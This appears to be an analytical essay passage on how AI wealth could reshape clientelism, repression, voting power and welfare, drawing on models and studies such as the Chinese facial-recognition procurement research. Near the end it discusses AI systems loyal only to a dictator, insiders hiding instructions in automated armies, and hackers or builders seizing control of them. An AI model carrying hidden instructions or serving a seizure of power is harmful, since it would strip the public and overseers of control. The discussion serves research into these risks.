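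The history of oil states offers some reassurance that rulers will not return to repression. Eibl and Hertog note that welfare systems tend to last once they exist, partly because cutting them gives the opposition something to rally around. Oman's left-wing movements had virtually disappeared by the late 1970s, but its government still provides generous services. The incentive Drago and Laine describe is less alarming than they make it sound, since rulers have not acted on it for about half a century. However, rulers have to worry about protests against cuts only if protesters can do some damage. If AI surveillance and drones took that power away, welfare systems would lose one of their protections.

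Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*, model a state that acts for the owners of capital and faces a possible revolt by workers. A worker who stays out of the revolt earns a wage w. One who joins bears a cost c and gains b if the revolt succeeds. A worker who puts the chance of success at p will join if

pb − c > w

The gain b rises with capital income per worker, so automation makes revolt more attractive by shifting income from workers to owners. With a wage of 50, a cost of 10 and a gain of 100, a worker needs a chance of success above 60 percent for revolt to be worthwhile. If the wage falls to 30 and the gain rises to 200, the threshold drops to 20 percent.

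The state can respond by slowing automation, by paying for public goods that workers would risk losing if they revolted, or by repression. More automation requires more redistribution to keep workers quiet, while repression costs a fixed share of output. As capital accumulates, the state therefore comes to prefer repression, unless repression is very expensive or the threat of revolt is very weak. In the long run, machines do all the work and the state controls the workers by force.

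Serious threats push the state towards repression in this model, but the threatened states in the oil study expanded welfare as well as repression. The source of the money may explain part of the difference, because an oil ruler can pay for schools without taxing the elite, while the state in the model has to tax the owners it represents. A government that collected AI rents directly might behave more like Oman's than like one acting for private owners of AI.

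The assumption that repression has a fixed cost also matters. Human soldiers may want more pay as the work gets more brutal, or refuse to do it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe two ways this restrains governments today. If a government badly harms the people it recruits its soldiers and police from, those forces may stage a coup or stand aside while others overthrow it. Individual officers can also disobey orders. Automated forces would weaken both restraints and make the fixed-cost assumption more realistic.

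Kulveit and colleagues also make the argument about taxes, but they are less sure that human rulers would benefit. Politicians might rely on AI to advise them, draft laws and carry out policy until neither they nor the voters had much influence over important decisions.

### Would voters keep their power?

In a democracy, people could vote for a share of the income from AI. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly strong democracies did not. Norway, for example, had decades of stable democracy and a competent civil service before it found oil. This is encouraging for today's established democracies, unless AI also removes whatever keeps them democratic.

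von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams*, fears that it will. Reviewing research on why rulers extended the vote, von Knebel finds that they needed willing recruits for mass armies, and that most universal suffrage laws in Europe came around major wars. Industry also needed educated workers, which gave those workers bargaining power. Automation could end both needs. The review concentrates on reforms that leaders made themselves and sets revolutions aside, which favours explanations based on leaders' interests. And democracies do not seem to need mass armies to survive, since many of them ended conscription decades ago without taking away anyone's vote.

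Even if people keep the vote, AI companies could use their wealth to influence politicians, who would then be among their clients. In this scenario, which Carvalho presents as part of an unlikely worst case, the companies would spend on lobbying, political patronage and persuasion. Governments that had lost much of their income tax revenue would also need a deal with the companies to finance their basic work, which would give the companies a say in what the government paid for.

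### Goodwill and abundance

People in power may also help others because they care about them. Governments already pay for the care of severely disabled people who will never pay much tax and have little political influence, which is hard to explain by revenue or fear alone. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine concede that culture and institutions can resist incentives, but they expect incentives to win in the long run because states must compete with one another. One of their examples is the change from bronze to iron. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, and this elite held power. Iron could equip whole armies, and power and wealth spread more widely. If AI made ordinary people useless in war and work, states that spent heavily on them might fall behind.

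How far a generous country falls behind depends on what its generosity costs. If a decent income for everyone takes 20 percent of a country's output today and output grows tenfold, the same income will take 2 percent. A country could afford that without weakening itself much, and the rich might need only modest goodwill to pay for it. Drago and Laine agree that abundance would soften competition, but they do not trust an arrangement in which most people have no power to defend their share. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI systems might compete with people for land, energy and raw materials. Food and housing could then become more expensive even as the economy grew, and a decent income for everyone would take more than 2 percent of output.

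## Whom an AI-rich elite would still have to pay, and with what

A rich elite might share its income out of goodwill, but clientelism would survive only where the elite still needed something that people could refuse to supply.

### What a ruler would still need

Being needed does not guarantee a good price. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, models bargaining between people and advanced AI. If AI remains a tool, the people who control it take its place in the model, so the results can also describe an elite. Let θ be the fraction of its output that the elite could still produce if everyone else stopped cooperating, and γ the fraction that everyone else could destroy in a conflict. An elite that cares nothing for others will give up a share x of resources only if

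x < 1 − θ + γ

An elite that could produce 95 percent of its output alone, and could lose 2 percent in a conflict, would give up less than 7 percent.

An AI-rich elite has to pay a premium only to suppliers whom nobody can undercut. Mohseni shows that if several groups can supply the same thing, they bid the price down until each gets no more than it would have had without a deal. A data centre operator that needs 200 technicians and can choose among 2,000 will pay them little more than they could earn elsewhere, but a union of all 2,000 could demand much more.

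Taxpayers would probably lose most of their bargaining power. Taxes on labour are governments' largest source of revenue, and they shrink as automation spreads (Irwin, Wu and Barez, *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, 2026). Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka expect nearly all income under full automation to go to the owners of physical capital, mainly computing hardware and robots (*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, 2026). AI software would earn a shrinking share because it is easy to copy and the machines it runs on are scarce. A government that needed revenue would have to bargain with the owners of those machines, who could threaten to build the next ones abroad.

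Soldiers and officials would lose power more unevenly. The forum post *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* notes that autonomous forces still need supply chains, maintenance and organisation, but that when a ruler needs fewer people for policing and war, fewer people's refusal matters. A commander who can redirect a whole drone fleet is harder to replace than a drone mechanic. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, expect AI to take over many decisions that the law now leaves to officials' judgement. Those officials would lose the chance to delay or soften an order they thought wrong. Voters' power comes from the ruler having to leave office after losing an election, so it does not depend on what their work is worth.

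AI also creates new needs, including advanced chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes the West's reliance on Taiwan as the only source of the most advanced AI chips. A supplier in that position can demand large concessions, and most of its customers' governments cannot use their police against it. Energy companies would have less leverage unless one of them controlled the only grid connection a data centre could use. Most engineers would be replaceable, except the few who could change whose orders the AI obeyed. Rival elites could finance a challenger, so a ruler might buy them off. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect foreign governments to threaten sabotage against any state that seeks dominance through AI, and a ruler would have to deter those governments or negotiate with them.

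Many of these payments would be ordinary business transactions. A technician paid to repair servers is a client only if they would lose the job for supporting the opposition.

### If citizens still vote

Automation could make votes cheaper to buy by reducing voters' incomes, although the original work on the broker model did not apply it to AI. In the logarithmic example used earlier, the smallest payment that wins a voter is proportional to the voter's income. Suppose that a vote costs 1 percent of a year's income. If automation cuts a voter's income from 30,000 dollars to 3,000, the price of that vote falls from 300 dollars to 30. Five million such votes would then cost 150 million dollars instead of 1.5 billion. This fall would reverse the rise in prices that helped to end vote buying in Britain and the United States. A secure income of 20,000 dollars from the state would bring the price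 back up to 200 dollars.

AI might also do some of the broker's work. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) suggests that an autocrat could use AI's predictions to provide "targeted sticks and carrots". A party with access to people's messages, movements and purchases could estimate who was wavering and who needed money. It could then pay indifferent voters directly, without relying on brokers who favour loyal voters and keep part of the budget. Cheaper and better-aimed payments could make clientelism attractive to party leaders again.

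This remains speculative and faces practical obstacles. AI cannot observe how anyone votes in a polling booth, so the party would be acting on a guess. People also have to act on what the system finds. Bullock and colleagues cite a field evaluation of software that identified fraudulent firms for a tax department. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department had no clear procedure for handling them and followed up late and inconsistently.

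### If only a small coalition has to be paid

Where elections do not decide who rules, automation could shrink the winning coalition. In the earlier example, with a budget of 1,000 and a selectorate of 1,000, ten essential supporters get about 10.1 each. If AI makes five of them unnecessary, the other five get about 20.1 each, and the total stays just over 100. The ruler saves almost nothing because a challenger can now divide the same 1,000 among five people, and the ruler has to match that larger offer to each. A single essential supporter would get about 100. In this model, the ruler stops paying only when the last essential supporter becomes unnecessary.

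AI could also change the selectorate. If only ten people knew enough about the systems to fill the five places, a defector would have a good chance of keeping a place under the next ruler. The current ruler would then have to pay each member about 36, raising the total to about 182. If AI let ordinary officials do the experts' work, the selectorate would grow and the payments would fall again. These figures extend the model to automation, which it was not designed for, but they suggest that a narrow group of experts could cost more than a larger group of generals.

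A ruler may also use a new industry to change who belongs to the coalition. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, an interview about research on dictatorships, Kaire (2026) argues that new sources of wealth let leaders bring in new allies and weaken established elites. Kaire's main example is China, where one of Xi Jinping's closest allies leads the new Central Science and Technology Commission, which oversees AI. The state has promoted AI firms that share Xi's priorities and disciplined more independent technology entrepreneurs. If the heads of the favoured firms owe their success to Xi, they could become "an alternative base of support" and give him more room to resist party veterans.

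Kaire adds that nobody yet knows the extent of this. Governments also promote strategic industries and place trusted people in charge of them for reasons unrelated to coalition building. Better evidence would be firms losing contracts or licences after their owners withheld political support, or Xi overruling established elites with the new owners' backing.

### What could replace a job

A job is a credible reward only while the patron benefits from the client's work. Robinson and Verdier's model does not cover what would replace jobs if machines did that work, but the qualities that made jobs useful as rewards suggest some candidates.

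Regular cash payments suit the patron because they are easy to stop. The client can trust them only while the patron needs continuing support, as a ruler does from a general who could still lead a coup. A government contract is more like a job. If a company supplies chips that the ruler needs every year, the ruler has a reason to keep paying after the company has given its support. The company also has a reason to keep the ruler in power if a successor would buy from somebody else.

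Shares in an AI company would tie their holders to a ruler if the company's value depended on the ruler's favour. But once holders own the shares outright and courts protect their ownership, they can change sides and keep the money. A patron would prefer to release the shares over many years or keep the power to cancel them. Access to computing power is easier to withdraw. The owner of a data centre could cut off a disloyal business within minutes, and could perhaps tell from how the business used the machines that it was helping a rival. A client who relied on that access would have good reason to stay loyal, but little protection if the patron broke a promise.

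Rulers can also reward supporters without giving them money. Kaire studied dictatorships that opened their economies to private business, which threatened the influence of party officials and officers. Where those insiders were strong, leaders often reassured them by repressing outsiders. Mexico's presidents, for example, compensated the party elite for accepting reforms by cracking down on an opposition they had long tolerated. A ruler whose AI industry threatened older elites might do the same, repressing ordinary people to keep the coalition together.

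### Police and facial recognition in China

China offers some evidence on what happens when a state replaces part of its police work with AI. Beraja and colleagues used a news database to collect 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They then searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 facial-recognition firms. They followed each prefecture, an administrative area below the province, over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases by police and other security agencies rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter.

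Something else, such as a local boom, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To check, the researchers looked only at unrest they could predict from local weather, such as thunder or heavy rain, at times of unrest elsewhere in China. The estimated effect was then larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

It was harder to establish whether the purchases worked, because the police bought most where unrest was already likely. *How an "AI-tocracy" emerges* (Dizikes, 2023) quotes the researchers as acknowledging that they "cannot directly estimate the effect" on unrest. But they found that weather which usually brought people onto the streets had less effect where the police had already bought more facial recognition. Purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference. This is reasonable evidence that the technology deterred protest.

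Agencies that bought more of the technology later hired fewer police and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. The state therefore had fewer officers to keep loyal, but it gained suppliers with an interest in repression. Two years after winning its first security contract in an area with recent unrest, a firm had produced about 49 percent more software, including products for commercial customers, and its chance of starting to export had tripled.

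These suppliers probably had little power over the state, since the government could choose among 1,095 firms that had each held at least one security contract. The study does not show that firms had to give political support to win contracts, so it is evidence of profitable procurement but not of patronage. Beraja and colleagues do not credit AI with most of China's political stability. Their data end in 2020, and today's systems can do far more than recognise faces.

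Rulers without an AI industry can buy the technology abroad. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) finds that autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI after domestic unrest. Such a ruler might need fewer loyal police but would depend more on China for equipment and updates.

### If the ruler needs nobody's loyalty

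*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes how a ruler might escape most of these dependencies. Human supporters can turn against a dictator, but an army, police force and bureaucracy of AI systems that obeyed only the dictator would not. The regime could also store a copy of a loyal system and regularly replace its workforce with fresh copies, so that loyalty did not fade.

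MacAskill and Moorhouse expect leaders to rely on "a much smaller coalition of supporters". If the coalition shrank to nothing, patronage would end. The ruler might still give people money out of kindness or vanity, but the recipients would have nothing to bargain with if the ruler stopped.

A ruler may find it difficult to do without human supporters entirely, because someone has to build and maintain the machines. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that insiders could hide instructions in an automated army, and that hackers or the company that built it could seize control. The ruler would have to keep the loyalty of anyone able to inspect, update or shut down the system. If five engineers could hand the army to a challenger, those five would be the winning coalition. The ruler could let AI do the engineers' work as well, but would then have to trust systems that no loyal human could check.

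*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and argues that AI will eventually make authoritarian states less secure because AI systems can move across borders, are hard to punish, and can only simulate loyalty to a party or nation. The last point seems weak, since a ruler needs obedience, whether or not it is sincere. The problem of punishment is more serious, because the penalty for a failed coup can deter a human lieutenant from joining one but would not deter a hacked AI army.

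Surveillance may also fail to predict what people will do. In *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, Weber (2025) agrees that AI can reduce the Communist Party's reliance on police officers, but expects people to remain inventive and unpredictable, especially when officials' mistakes cause hardship. Automated forces might still put down a protest that surveillance had not predicted.

### Would a dividend be a programme or a bribe?

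Several proposals would give everyone a share of the income from AI. Whether they would be programmatic depends on how easily a ruler could withhold the money from opponents.

Growiec and colleagues describe a plan by Larsen and others under which governments would limit the production of robots and computing hardware, auction permits to build them, and pay the revenue to everyone as a "Citizen's Dividend". The dividend would be as programmatic as a universal pension if every adult received the same amount and could go to court over a missed payment, but it would be clientelism on a vast scale if officials could stop paying anyone who joined a protest. Losing the dividend would be worse than losing a food parcel, because it might be a person's whole income.

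If a government could cut the dividend only for everyone at once, people who opposed the government would lose no more than their neighbours, so the payment would not be clientelist. The government could still threaten to cut the dividend if the opposition won, much as Singapore's ruling party tied housing repairs to how each block voted.

Universal payments can also shrink as a share of capital income without anyone breaking the rules. Growiec and colleagues note that capital owners would have a reason to lobby for a basic income that grew more slowly than their profits. If a dividend starts at 20 percent of capital income and grows by 5 percent a year while capital income grows by 10 percent, it will be about 8 percent of capital income after 20 years. One alternative is universal basic capital, which gives each person a right to a share of capital income, so the payment grows with profits.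 Growiec and colleagues add that people must not be able to sell these rights, or ownership would become concentrated again.

Hendrycks and colleagues worry that a government could share out wealth and later withhold it. They propose giving each citizen a unique key to a portion of the country's computing power, which only that citizen could use or lease to others. Citizens could then refuse to supply computing power, as workers can now refuse to work. If the keys controlled 30 percent of all computing power, the economy would lose the use of 3 percent when a tenth of citizens withheld theirs, and the full 30 percent in a general strike.

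Computing rights would be programmatic if everyone received the same key and officials could not cancel it, but their political value is less certain. Millions of people leasing identical computing power would compete with one another, so by Mohseni's reasoning each would have little leverage unless they organised. Poor people might lease their keys to a patron for years in return for immediate cash. A ruler who controlled the data centres could replace the locks or build new machines that needed no keys.

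Elections, courts and competing elites could keep any of these payments unconditional. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, expects electoral competition to push politicians in advanced democracies to respond to the harm automation causes. If one party threatened to take away the dividend, its rival could easily promise to keep it. Parties that expect to be out of power at times have a reason to accept binding rules, since a rival in office could otherwise cut off their voters. Judges can then protect individuals between elections, provided officials and police obey them.

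Boix expects AI to do more damage where democratic institutions are already weak, and these protections would be least reliable there. Boix also argues that wealthy people accept democracy more readily when they can move their assets out of a government's reach. A data centre is hard to move once built, so its owners may be easy to tax but may have more reason to oppose the voters who want to tax them.

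Irwin and colleagues want governments to tax AI use before they lose their incentive to look after citizens, and Mohseni argues that people should secure binding commitments while they still have leverage. Once that leverage is gone, someone or something must enforce the commitments. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that countries might one day build treaty terms into their automated armies, so that the armies could not break the treaties. A country could try to build its constitution into automated police in the same way, but someone would have to verify that the machines would obey the law over the ruler's orders.
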